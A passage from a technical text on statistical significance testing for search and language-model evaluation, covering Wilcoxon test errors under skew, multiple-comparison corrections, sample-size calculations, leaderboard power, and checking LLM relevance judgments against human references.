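The disagreement about Type I errors has a clearer cause. The Wilcoxon test requires differences to be symmetric. Two lists drawn from one model are interchangeable, so their differences are symmetric by construction, but two real engines can have equal means and asymmetric differences. Suppose A beats B by 0.4 on 20 of 100 topics and loses by 0.1 on the other 80. The mean difference is zero, and the t-test's p-value is 1. But $W^{+}$ is 1,810 when 2,525 is expected, so the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value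 below 0.01 in B's favour. This result is defensible because B wins on most topics, but it is a false positive if the question is whether the means differ, as it normally is for discriminative power.

*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) measured how often real differences are this lopsided. It used 1,209 runs from TREC tracks held between 2011 and 2021, which form 53,703 pairs within the same track and year. For each pair, Urbano computed the skewness of *D*, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a symmetric distribution, using four metrics and 50 topics. Half the pairs had a skewness above about 0.5 in absolute value, a quarter above 1 and a tenth above 1.5, the skewness of the example above. Samples of 50 look somewhat skewed even when the underlying distribution is symmetric, especially if it has heavy tails, but the observed values were much larger than this effect would produce.

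Urbano then simulated differences with a true mean of zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each condition. In a first demonstration with one asymmetric distribution, the Wilcoxon test gave false positives in 11.7% of samples with 50 inputs, 62.9% with 500 and 100% with 5,000. The rates for the t-test were 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0%. A second set of simulations varied the skewness over the range found in the TREC data:

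| Skewness of *D* | Share of TREC pairs below it | Wilcoxon, 50 inputs | t-test, 50 inputs | Wilcoxon, 500 inputs | t-test, 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 45.2% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 14.1% | 5.8% | 75.7% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 31.6% | 7.5% | 99.2% | 5.4% |

More inputs help the t-test because the distribution of the mean approaches normal, but they hurt the Wilcoxon test because asymmetry shifts the expected value of $W^{+}$ from its value under the null hypothesis, and a larger sample detects that shift more reliably. Heavy tails and coarse scores such as precision at ten did almost no harm to either test with 50 or more inputs. With only five inputs, the Wilcoxon test almost never rejected the null hypothesis, since its smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

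Urbano also examined 25 statistics textbooks to find out why the Wilcoxon test remains popular. The surveys Urbano cites found that about a quarter of search papers use it, compared with 65% for the t-test. Eighteen of the books say that non-parametric methods, which include the Wilcoxon test, make no assumptions. Only about half mention that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry. Five say the t-test assumes that the systems' scores are normal, and only one explicitly states that the normality assumption concerns the mean. A reader who switches to the Wilcoxon test because the scores don't look normal may be responding to skewness, which makes the Wilcoxon test invalid.

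The case against the Wilcoxon test is strong for large test sets and weaker for traditional ones. With 50 topics and the median skewness, its error rate is 6.1%, which is tolerable. Urbano also measured skewness over all pairs of systems, including those with large true differences. Type I errors can happen only when the true means are equal, and such pairs may well be less skewed. But earlier simulations by Urbano and colleagues, which gave the two systems equal score distributions, also found too many Wilcoxon errors, and the t-test has few drawbacks by comparison.

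Urbano did not analyse the permutation and bootstrap tests in the same way, and calls doing so a natural next step. The permutation test should avoid the same failure when the statistic is the mean, although it also assumes that labels are interchangeable. Random sign flips produce means centred on zero, with almost the same spread that the t-test estimates, so in large samples the two tests should agree even if *D* is skewed. In the 100-topic example above, both tests give a p-value of 1.

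These error rates imply a problem for measuring discriminative power, though none of these studies measured it. With the Wilcoxon test, metrics compared at the same significance level can have different risks of a Type I error, because some produce more skewed differences than others. For a set of equally good systems and 500 inputs, the test would separate 5% of the pairs under a metric with symmetric differences, but 45% under a metric whose differences have a skewness of 1. The second metric would look nine times as discriminative, although every separation would be a false positive. Urbano and colleagues found that differences in precision at ten are very symmetric in practice, so a comparison based on the Wilcoxon test could favour average precision over precision at ten because of skewness alone.

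### Testing many pairs at once

Even a test with the correct error rate produces false positives when applied to every pair of systems. Thirty systems form 435 pairs, so if none of the systems differed, about 22 pairs would be significant at the 0.05 level. The chance of at least one false positive among *k* tests is the *family-wise error rate*. For independent tests it equals $1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$, which is 54% for 15 tests, the number of pairs among six systems.

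The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of tests *k*. For 435 pairs, a p-value must be below about 0.0001. Holm's method relaxes the threshold step by step. It compares the smallest p-value with α/*k*, the next with α/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate below α.

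The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest *j* for which

$$p_j \le \frac{j}{k}\,\delta$$

where δ is the rate the experimenter will accept, and declares the *j* smallest significant. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides the right-hand side further, by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, so that the limit holds however the tests depend on one another.

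Suppose four systems give six p-values: 0.001, 0.009, 0.015, 0.03, 0.045 and 0.3. With both α and δ at 0.05, the number of significant pairs ranges from one to five:

| Procedure | Significant pairs out of six |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1 |

The randomised Tukey HSD ("honestly significant difference") test, which Sakai now prefers, corrects for multiple comparisons as part of the test. Its null hypothesis is that all the systems are identical. The test shuffles each topic's scores among all the systems and records the gap between the highest and lowest system means. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value for a pair of systems is the share of shuffles in which that gap was larger than the pair's observed difference in means. Sakai's *Discpower*, a toolkit for calculating discriminative power, uses this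 test.

Discriminative power drops sharply when the randomised Tukey test replaces the paired bootstrap. *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents* (Sakai, 2013) ran both tests on 20 TREC runs (190 pairs) with 24 queries. The metrics score how well the first ten results serve the different meanings of a query, such as "office" as a workplace or a program. Intent recall is the share of those meanings that the results cover. D♯-nDCG averages intent recall with a version of nDCG. DIN-Q and P+Q both build on Q-measure and treat meanings that call for a single page differently from those that call for many.

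| Metric | Pairs separated, bootstrap | Pairs separated, randomised Tukey |
|---|---|---|
| Intent recall | 52.6% | 26.8% |
| D♯-nDCG | 50.0% | 29.5% |
| DIN-Q | 34.7% | 3.7% |
| P+Q | 34.2% | 18.4% |

The choice of test affects how metrics compare because the Tukey test lowers some metrics' percentages more than others. Most metrics stay in roughly the same order, but DIN-Q and P+Q are level under the bootstrap, and P+Q separates five times as many pairs as DIN-Q under the Tukey test. Sakai could not explain why P+Q did relatively well. One possible reason is that the Tukey test applies a single cutoff and ignores each pair's own scatter, so a metric that yields many small, consistent differences would lose the most from the change.

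The Tukey test also makes the result for one pair depend on which other systems are in the set. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, call corrections critical for experimental work. They distinguish an organiser who compares all 50 to 150 runs in a TREC track from a research group that compares about ten runs of its own. An uncorrected t-test gives the same p-value for a pair in both settings. The Bonferroni threshold changes with the number of pairs, and in the classical Tukey test, which they use, the estimate of scatter changes as well. This is another reason not to compare shares of significant pairs across different sets of runs.

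How much the corrections reduce power is less settled. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compared them on simulated sets of three, five and ten systems, using a simulation method from *Testing the Tests*, a 2021 follow-up to the score-distribution study. When all the systems were equal, only the randomised Tukey test kept the family-wise error rate at 5% throughout. Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg came close with 50 topics, and corrected t-tests had error rates well below 5%. When all the systems differed, Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg had the most power of the corrected tests, and the Tukey test had almost none with five or ten systems.

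Otero and colleagues' power figures measure how often a procedure found *every* pair significant, which favours some procedures over others. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the largest p-value with δ itself, so it declares all pairs significant exactly when the uncorrected test does. It therefore cannot lose power on this measure, though it may on others. The same measure puts the Tukey test at a large disadvantage, because even the smallest of the 45 gaps must exceed a cutoff based on the range of all ten systems.

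Otero and colleagues also used real data, 35 runs on 687 topics, and measured the share of truly different pairs that each procedure found from smaller samples of topics. Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg again did best among the corrected tests, and the Tukey test did worst with more than 50 topics. But they classed 590 of the 595 pairs as truly different and left out the other five, so a procedure that declared every pair significant would have had a perfect score. The experiment shows that the Tukey test misses many real differences, but it cannot show whether the extra pairs Wilcoxon finds are worth the risk of false positives.

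Their recommendation of Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg therefore relies on the simulated error rates, and the simulation again draws equal systems from the same model, which makes their differences symmetric. Urbano notes that corrections assume accurate p-values, so no correction can fix a test that fails under realistic asymmetry. A t-test or permutation test with Benjamini–Hochberg avoids that problem and is less strict than the Tukey test. Benjamini–Hochberg also suits counting significant pairs because it limits the share that are false positives.

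Researchers have not settled on one significance test. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) uses the randomised Tukey test with 2,000 shuffles to compare search metrics. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports discriminative power under both a Tukey test and a t-test, and the results largely agree. Reporting both takes little extra work, and a ranking of metrics that holds under both is unlikely to be an artifact of either test.

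## How many test inputs are needed

Before collecting any inputs, an experimenter can estimate how many they will need to compare two systems. The estimate depends on the significance level, the target power, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of the per-input differences *D*.

### The sample-size formula

Over *n* inputs, the mean difference between two systems has a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$. At a two-sided significance level α, the result is significant if the observed mean lies at least $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 for a level of 5%. Suppose the true difference δ sits exactly at that threshold. The observed mean falls above δ about half the time and below it the other half, so the power is only 50%. For a power of 1 − β, δ has to lie a further $z_\beta$ standard errors out, which is 0.84 for 80%:

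$$\delta = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is the smallest detectable difference for a given *n*. Solving for *n* gives the sample size:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the TREC data that Urbano used to study the Wilcoxon test, the median $\sigma_D$ was 0.22. To detect a gap of 0.05 at 5% significance and 80% power, an experimenter needs 2.80² × 0.22² / 0.05², or about 152 topics. With the traditional 50 topics, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.087. An observed gap of 0.061 is significant with 50 topics, but a test would miss a true gap of that size half the time.

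The number of topics needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 0.025 requires about 608 topics, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 3,800.

The formula treats $\sigma_D$ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the data. Sakai (2015), in *Topic set size design*, corrects for this by adding $z_{\alpha/2}^2/2$, which is about 2 inputs at the 5% level. For a gap of half a standard deviation, the correction raises the estimate from 31.4 to 33.3, and a more exact calculation gives 34. For 152 topics, the correction hardly matters.

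The choice of $\sigma_D$ matters much more. For the two TREC 3 engines, whose differences have a standard deviation of about 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.05 would take only 71 topics. Sakai's *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* (2016) estimates that about 300 topics are needed for mean average precision and more than 700 for expected reciprocal rank, a metric that depends heavily on where the first good documents appear. Those numbers imply standard deviations of about 0.31 and 0.47. Sakai estimates the variance conservatively, preferring too many topics to too few, which probably explains part of the difference from Urbano's median. Even so, expected reciprocal rank needs more than twice as many topics as mean average precision, so an experimenter has to choose the metric before the number of topics.

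Few search collections come near these sizes. According to Sakai, Jones and Van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975 that fewer than 75 topics had no real value and that 250 was the minimum acceptable number, but 50 to 100 became the norm.

### When the score is right or wrong

Many tests of language models score each answer 1 or 0. *D* is then 0 except on inputs where exactly one system is right, where it is 1 or −1. If those inputs are a share *d* of the total, the variance of *D* is *d* − δ², which is close to *d* when the gap δ is small. The smallest detectable gap is then roughly $2.80\sqrt{d/n}$.

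*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, applies this calculation to its own ranking, at a stricter significance level of 1%. It has 322 items, and any two of the top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. The smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the top five is 2.8. A single language has about 26 items, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to differ by 34 points for the difference to be detectable. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language.

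Since *d* depends on which two systems are compared, one test set can be large enough for some comparisons and too small for others. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found that adding evidence to the model's input changed whether the answer was correct on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, far fewer than choosing different video frames did. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from added evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection.

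The normal approximation fails when the systems disagree on only a handful of inputs. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tests add-on controllers for language-model agents on 60 tasks per benchmark. If a controller never makes a task worse, it must improve at least six tasks, or 10 percentage points, to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. This is because six coin tosses all land the same way with probability 0.031, while five do so with probability 0.0625. With 60 tasks, a controller that truly improves 5% of tasks would produce a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would take 157 tasks.

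The paper calls those 10 points the minimum detectable effect, but they are the smallest *observed* gap that can be significant. By the same binomial calculation, a true improvement of 10 points would be significant only 56% of the time with 60 tasks, and 80% power requires a true improvement of about 13 points.

Published figures for detectable gaps can also hide a larger sample than they appear to describe. *Music I Care About* (2026), a test of how well language models perceive music, gives the smallest detectable gap as 30 points with 15 questions, 8 points with 150 and 2 points with 1,500. Each of its significance tests compares two models over ten random subsets of the stated size, so the figure for 150 questions draws on up to 1,500 answers per model. If two models disagree on 30% of questions, the formula gives 12.5 points for a single set of 150. (The music test does require every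 pair of models to differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction, which pushes its figures the other way.)

### What pairing and repeated answers buy

All these sample sizes assume that both systems receive the same inputs. Without pairing, *n* rises in proportion to the variance. The table breaks down by dataset the increases that Gao and colleagues found in human ratings of translations:

| Translations rated | Average increase in variance without pairing | Inputs per system for a task that takes 152 with pairing |
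|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–Russian | 181% | 427 |
| WMT22 English–German | 128% | 347 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 128% | 347 |
| WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian | 56% | 237 |
| WMT23 Japanese–English | 18% | 179 |
| WMT23 English–Chinese | 16% | 176 |

Pairing reduced the variance for at least 98% of system pairs in every set. If both systems' scores have the same variance, an increase of 181% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between the scores, and an increase of 16% to about 0.14. Annotators marked individual errors in the three WMT22 sets, where pairing helped most, and gave overall scores in the two WMT23 sets. The languages and systems also changed, so the data cannot show whether the rating method caused the difference.

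Pairing similarly reduces the number of questions needed to compare language models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired designs on 40 pairs of results and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is the paired one.

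Converting a calculator's unpaired sample size into a paired one can give the wrong number. In Kotawala's example, two models answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, and the paired formula requires 1,028 questions. Kotawala reports that Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all give 736 per group. Multiplying 736 by 1 − 0.3, the usual adjustment for pairing, gives 515, about half the correct number. The error arises because 736 accounts for the variance of only one group's scores, while a difference contains the variance of both. Two separate groups need 1,471 questions each, which is what the Python library statsmodels returned, and the same adjustment then gives 1,030. Users can avoid this error by checking whether a calculator's figure includes the variance of one group or both before adjusting it.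 Kotawala does not say how often published evaluations contain this error.

Asking each model the same question several times also lowers the variance. In Miller's version of the formula, $\sigma_D^2$ has three parts:

$$\sigma_D^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each model's answers to a fixed question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. With 198 questions, an ω² of 1/12 and answer variances of 1/6, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller's figures, 13.2 and 7.5, use a slightly larger ω².) Spreading the same number of answers over 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.1 points. New questions help more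 because repeated answers cannot reduce ω², so repeating answers makes sense when good questions are scarce.

### Test sets too small for their rankings

Researchers in language processing long ignored these calculations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, which appeared in 2020, examined GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tests. It estimated the smallest detectable gain over the best existing model and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record:

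| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Most papers did not release their models' individual answers, so these estimates rely on a regression that predicts how often two models agree. By the same method, only 46% of the reported comparisons had 80% power. For translation, 2,000 sentences gave about 75% power to detect a gain of one point in BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation.

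Human evaluations were even weaker. Of the rating-scale experiments at a major 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. In simulations based on larger rating datasets with typical variance, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale.

A small sample also distorts the differences that reach significance. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer system B. In a sample of 25, a preference for B is significant only if at least 18 people (72%) choose it, so every significant result in B's favour exaggerates its lead.

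Test sets have grown since then, but the gaps between competing models have often shrunk. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) makes the same complaint about comparisons between full language models and versions compressed to four bits per parameter. Kotawala checked two public leaderboards by dividing the actual number of questions *N* by the number *N*\* that the formula requires for the observed gap:

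$$q = \frac{N}{N^*}$$

At 5% significance and 80% power, a ranking of two models meets the target if *q* is at least 1. Kotawala compared every pair of five similarly sized models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, a ranking of freely available models. Of the 40 rankings, 11 missed the target. All seven with gaps within 2 points missed it, as did four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 with larger gaps met it. In the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models missed the target.

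A pair of models can fail this test and still differ significantly. Since *q* uses the observed gap, it contains the same information as the p-value. It reaches 1 when the gap is 2.80 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Two models with a gap of 0.46 points over 10,042 questions differed significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.049), but their *q* was only about a half. In effect, the 29 rankings that passed correspond to a discriminative power of 72.5% at a significance level of 0.005. However, at least six of the seven closest pairs were not significant even at the 5% level.

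Testing many pairs requires even more inputs. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests multiplies the required sample size by 2.11, so a comparison that needs 152 inputs would need about 320. With that correction, 14 of the 40 rankings failed.

Grouped questions can have a much larger effect. If inputs come in groups of average size $\bar{m}$, and the differences *D* within a group have correlation *r*, the required sample grows by a factor of $1 + (\bar{m} - 1)r$. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, *r* was only 0.036, but that raised the requirement more than 30-fold, from 432 questions to 13,621. With subjects as groups, six of the nine neighbouring pairs failed.

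The number of failures depends on how one groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping by difficulty gave nine. The correction also assumes that the 14 subjects are a sample from a wider range. Someone who wants to know which model would win on new questions from the same 14 subjects does not need the correction, and for that purpose the fourth-placed model's lead of 6.6 points is secure.

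### Why a metric can need fewer inputs than people

Human ratings of the same text vary a lot, which makes $\sigma_D$ large. Scores also vary from sentence to sentence, so many ratings are needed even from an ideal annotator who always gives each sentence the average score that many people would give it. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale with 95% power would take at least 10,000 unpaired ratings per system from such an annotator. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were less than three points apart.

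An automatic metric's scores usually vary less, but it may rank the worse system higher no matter how many inputs it scores. Wei and Jia separated these two sources of error, variance and bias, for 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarizers. They resampled the data 10,000 times and counted how often each method ranked the worse system of a pair higher. Bias is the share of pairs a method would still get wrong with unlimited inputs, and variance is the additional error from having a limited number.

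| Method | Task | Error from bias | Error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Translation | 0 (assumed) | 4.7% |
| BERTScore | Translation | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| BLEU | Translation | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Human ratings | Summarization | 0 (assumed) | 4.6% |
| ROUGE | Summarization | 29.4% | 0.8% |

BERTScore uses a neural network to compare a text with a human reference, and ROUGE counts overlapping word sequences. With thousands of ratings per translation system, people made fewer errors than any metric. With fewer ratings, their errors increased, while BERTScore's error from bias stayed at 8.6%. People and BERTScore had the same error rate at about 600 ratings per system, so an experimenter who could collect only 300 would have made fewer errors, on average, by using BERTScore. The summarization metrics were so biased that their low variance was little help.

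The comparison depends on the average human rating being correct. Many of the translation ratings came from crowdworkers, who overlook errors that professional linguists notice, and other ways of collecting ratings can produce different rankings. Averaging over all pairs also hides where a metric fails.

More recent results show that low variance can be misleading. BERTScore differences were significant for more than half of the system pairs where differences in human ratings were not, which raises the metric's discriminative power whether or not it scores the better system higher. Gao and colleagues compared MetricX, a stronger translation metric, on 880 segments with human ratings on only 80 of them. For some pairs of systems, MetricX still had less power than the human ratings to detect which system was better. They also computed 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA, a metric that prompts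 a language model for a score. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference in human scores. Scoring more segments would narrow the intervals without correcting the bias, so Gao and colleagues combine metric scores with a smaller number of human ratings.

### Discriminative power at different sample sizes

The table shows what share of system pairs a metric with a $\sigma_D$ of 0.22 would separate on average at the 5% significance level, if every pair has the same true gap:

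| True gap | 50 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 25% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The same metric can have a discriminative power of 10% or 100%, depending on the number of inputs and the systems compared. A figure of 90% could come from 50 inputs and very different systems or from 200 inputs and more similar ones. Readers can learn almost nothing about the metric from such a figure unless they also know how many inputs and which systems were used.

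One metric's lead over another also depends on these conditions. Suppose a second metric produces the same gap of 0.05 but has a $\sigma_D$ of 0.30. It separates 22% of pairs with 50 inputs, 65% with 200 and practically all of them with 1,000. The first metric's lead is 14 percentage points, then about 24, then zero, although the second metric always needs 1.86 times as many inputs to separate the same share of pairs. That ratio, the square of 0.30/0.22, is easier to apply to a new experiment than a difference between two percentages. This is an argument for the power-based scores that Zhou and colleagues used. The ratio still depends on the systems, because a metric's scatter can vary greatly from pair to pair.

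## Significant differences that turn out to be wrong

Even with plenty of inputs, the share of significant pairs shows only how many pairs of systems a measure separates. A metric that ranks systems by name would separate every pair without measuring their quality. To check whether the right pairs are significant, an experimenter needs a reference they trust more than the measure under test. The reference is usually a set of judgments by human assessors when testing a cheap set of relevance judgments, and a set of human ratings when testing an automatic metric. The experimenter tests every pair of systems for significance under both the measure and the reference, then compares the results.

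### Four outcomes for each pair

Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023), in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?*, treated this comparison as a classification problem. ("Qrels" is the search field's word for relevance judgments.) They studied methods that save assessors' time by choosing which documents to judge and in what order. The systems and the search metric stay the same and only the judgments change. Each pair of systems then falls into one of four cells:

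| | Significant under the reference | Not significant under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Significant under the candidate | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a Type I error |
| Not significant under the candidate | False negative (FN), a Type II error | True negative (TN) |

The errors here are disagreements with the reference, which need not be errors about the true difference between the systems.

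A simpler comparison, which Faggioli and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses only the totals. They call the share of significant pairs *sensitivity*, which is discriminative power under another name, and subtract the candidate's share from the reference's. With *T* pairs in all, the difference is

$$\Delta = \frac{TP + FN}{T} - \frac{TP + FP}{T} = \frac{FN - FP}{T}$$

When Δ is calculated by subtracting one count of significant pairs from the other, the true positives drop out and each false positive cancels a false negative. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) gives an example. Two sets of judgments produce equally many significant pairs, so Δ is zero, but the candidate set produces ten false positives and ten false negatives. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of systems is 0.92, which means that about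 96% of pairs are in the same order. Neither Δ nor tau reveals the 20 errors. Tau misses them because a pair can lose its significance without changing order if the gap between the two systems shrinks relative to its scatter.

Otero and colleagues' two measures do register the errors. Precision is the share of the candidate's significant pairs that are also significant under the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's significant pairs that the candidate recovers:

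$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

McKechnie and colleagues add the same two measures for the non-significant pairs, TN/(TN + FN) and TN/(TN + FP). They also borrow two summary scores from machine learning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists of results, with 1 for significant and 0 for not:

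$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 when a candidate's results are unrelated to the reference's. McKechnie and colleagues recommend it as the single number to report because that scale is easy to read.

Whether ten errors of each kind are many depends on how many pairs are significant to begin with. Suppose there are 465 pairs, and compare a reference that separates 173 of them with one that separates only 20:

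| | 173 significant pairs | 20 significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / FN / TN | 163 / 10 / 10 / 282 | 10 / 10 / 10 / 435 |
| Difference in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs classified correctly | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Precision and recall, significant pairs | 94.2% | 50.0% |
| Precision and recall, non-significant pairs | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.4% | 73.9% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.91 | 0.48 |

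In the right-hand column, half of the candidate's significant results are wrong and it misses half of the real ones, yet plain accuracy is as high as on the left because the many easy non-significant pairs dominate it. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient avoid that problem. They also score the metric that ranks systems by name at chance level. That metric calls every pair significant, so if the reference separates 173 of 465 pairs, it has a recall of 100% and a precision of 37%, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Its Matthews coefficient has a zero denominator and is set to 0 by convention. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting influence between artists, applies the same rule to a classifier that always answers yes.

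Every false negative lowers recall, so McKechnie and colleagues go too far when they argue that Otero and colleagues' measures disregard Type II errors. If there is at least one true positive, readers who know how many pairs the reference separates can work out all four cells of the confusion matrix from precision and recall. The measures for non-significant pairs therefore mostly make the same information easier to read.

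A more serious gap is that these measures ignore direction. The labels show whether two systems differ significantly, not which one is better. If a candidate metric reversed the sign of every score difference, the p-values in a two-sided test would not change. The metric would get perfect precision, perfect recall and a Matthews coefficient of 1 while ranking the worse system higher every time, and its tau would be −1. Using three labels (A better, B better, no significant difference) would fix this, with a significant result in the wrong direction counted as a separate type of error. Until that is standard, papers should report a rank correlation alongside the Matthews coefficient.

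### Relevance judgments from a language model

The cheapest alternative to human relevance judgments today is a language model that reads each query and document and labels the document's relevance. McKechnie and colleagues tested Llama 3, prompted without worked examples. They scored the systems submitted to the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020 with nDCG over the first ten results, first using the human judgments and then the model's. They tested for significance with the randomised Tukey test.

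| | TREC Deep Learning 2019 | TREC Deep Learning 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems | 465 | 1,711 |
| Significant under human judgments | 173 | 714 |
| Kendall's tau between the two rankings | 0.845 | 0.855 |
| False positives | 0 | 3 |
| False negatives | 85 | 384 |
| Significant pairs recovered | about half | about 46% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Despite a tau near 0.85, the model's labels were a reliable substitute for human ones only when they showed a significant difference between two systems. Such differences were almost always significant under the human labels too. But roughly a quarter of the pairs that the model's labels failed to separate were significantly different under the human labels. A research group that relied on the model would rarely report a false improvement, but it would discard many real ones.

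The paper does not establish why so many differences disappear. One possibility is that the model is lenient and marks most of the documents near the top of every ranking as relevant, so good and mediocre systems both score high and the gaps between them shrink. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the recovery rate for that model and prompt is a poor guide to what a stronger model would achieve.

More queries would recover some of the lost pairs, and they are an obvious thing to try because the model's labels cost little. They could also expose errors that don't show up in the present figures. A tau of 0.845 over 465 pairs means that the model's labels reverse the order of about 36 pairs of systems, and 0.855 over 1,711 pairs means about 124. Nearly all of these reversals are harmless so far because the gaps are not significant. Some are presumably due to chance and would disappear with more queries.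 Any that come from a consistent fault in the labels, such as a preference for one kind of document, would remain and eventually become significant, so the near absence of false positives may not hold with more queries.

McKechnie and colleagues also included a deliberately crude method, which marks the documents retrieved by the most systems as relevant, regardless of content. On the 2019 data it recovered none of the significant pairs, so its precision and recall were both zero. They report that about 63% of the pairs it left non-significant were correct, and they count this as information that Otero and colleagues' measures could not supply. However, 63% of all pairs are non-significant under the human judgments, so picking pairs at random would do as well. The Matthews coefficient is slightly below zero, which shows this without further calculation.

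The crude method's result on the 2020 data is harder to explain. Its tau was only 0.53, far below the language model's 0.86, but it recovered almost the same share of significant pairs and had the same Matthews coefficient, 0.57. The method may have misordered only systems that are close together, which the human judgments do not separate either. Or it may have found significant differences in the wrong direction for some pairs, which the two-label scheme counts as correct. The published figures fit both explanations, which have very different practical consequences.

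### How far to trust the reference

All these counts depend on the human judgments being correct. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which had people annotate the 2019 queries again, instead treats one expert's grades as subjective and another's as "equally plausible". If a system's standing falls under the new labels, its developers may have tuned it to the official assessors' preferences. If grades are subjective, a false positive or false negative may show only that two reasonable people disagree. A useful baseline for the language model would be the number of errors that a second group of human assessors makes against the first. Without it, we can't tell how many of the 384 false negatives come from ordinary disagreement, although disagreement alone is unlikely to explain an imbalance of 384 to 3.

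The reference results also come from significance tests, so they contain errors too. Ferro and Sanderson conclude that search experiments probably contain substantial numbers of Type I errors. Because the Tukey test is strict, some of a candidate's false positives may be real differences that the reference missed. Other errors occur only because the two p-values fall just on opposite sides of the threshold. Reporting the p-values of the misclassified pairs would distinguish these small disagreements from serious failures.

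Relevance judgments may also fail to reflect what users want. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues call most search evaluations a drastic simplification of the user's experience. A candidate that agrees perfectly with the human judgments can still miss whatever those judgments leave out.

### Bias in metrics judged against people

A translation metric can score any number of segments, but more segments do not remove its bias. Let δ be the true difference between two systems in human scores. The metric's average difference over *M* segments is then

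$$\hat{\delta} = \delta + b + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

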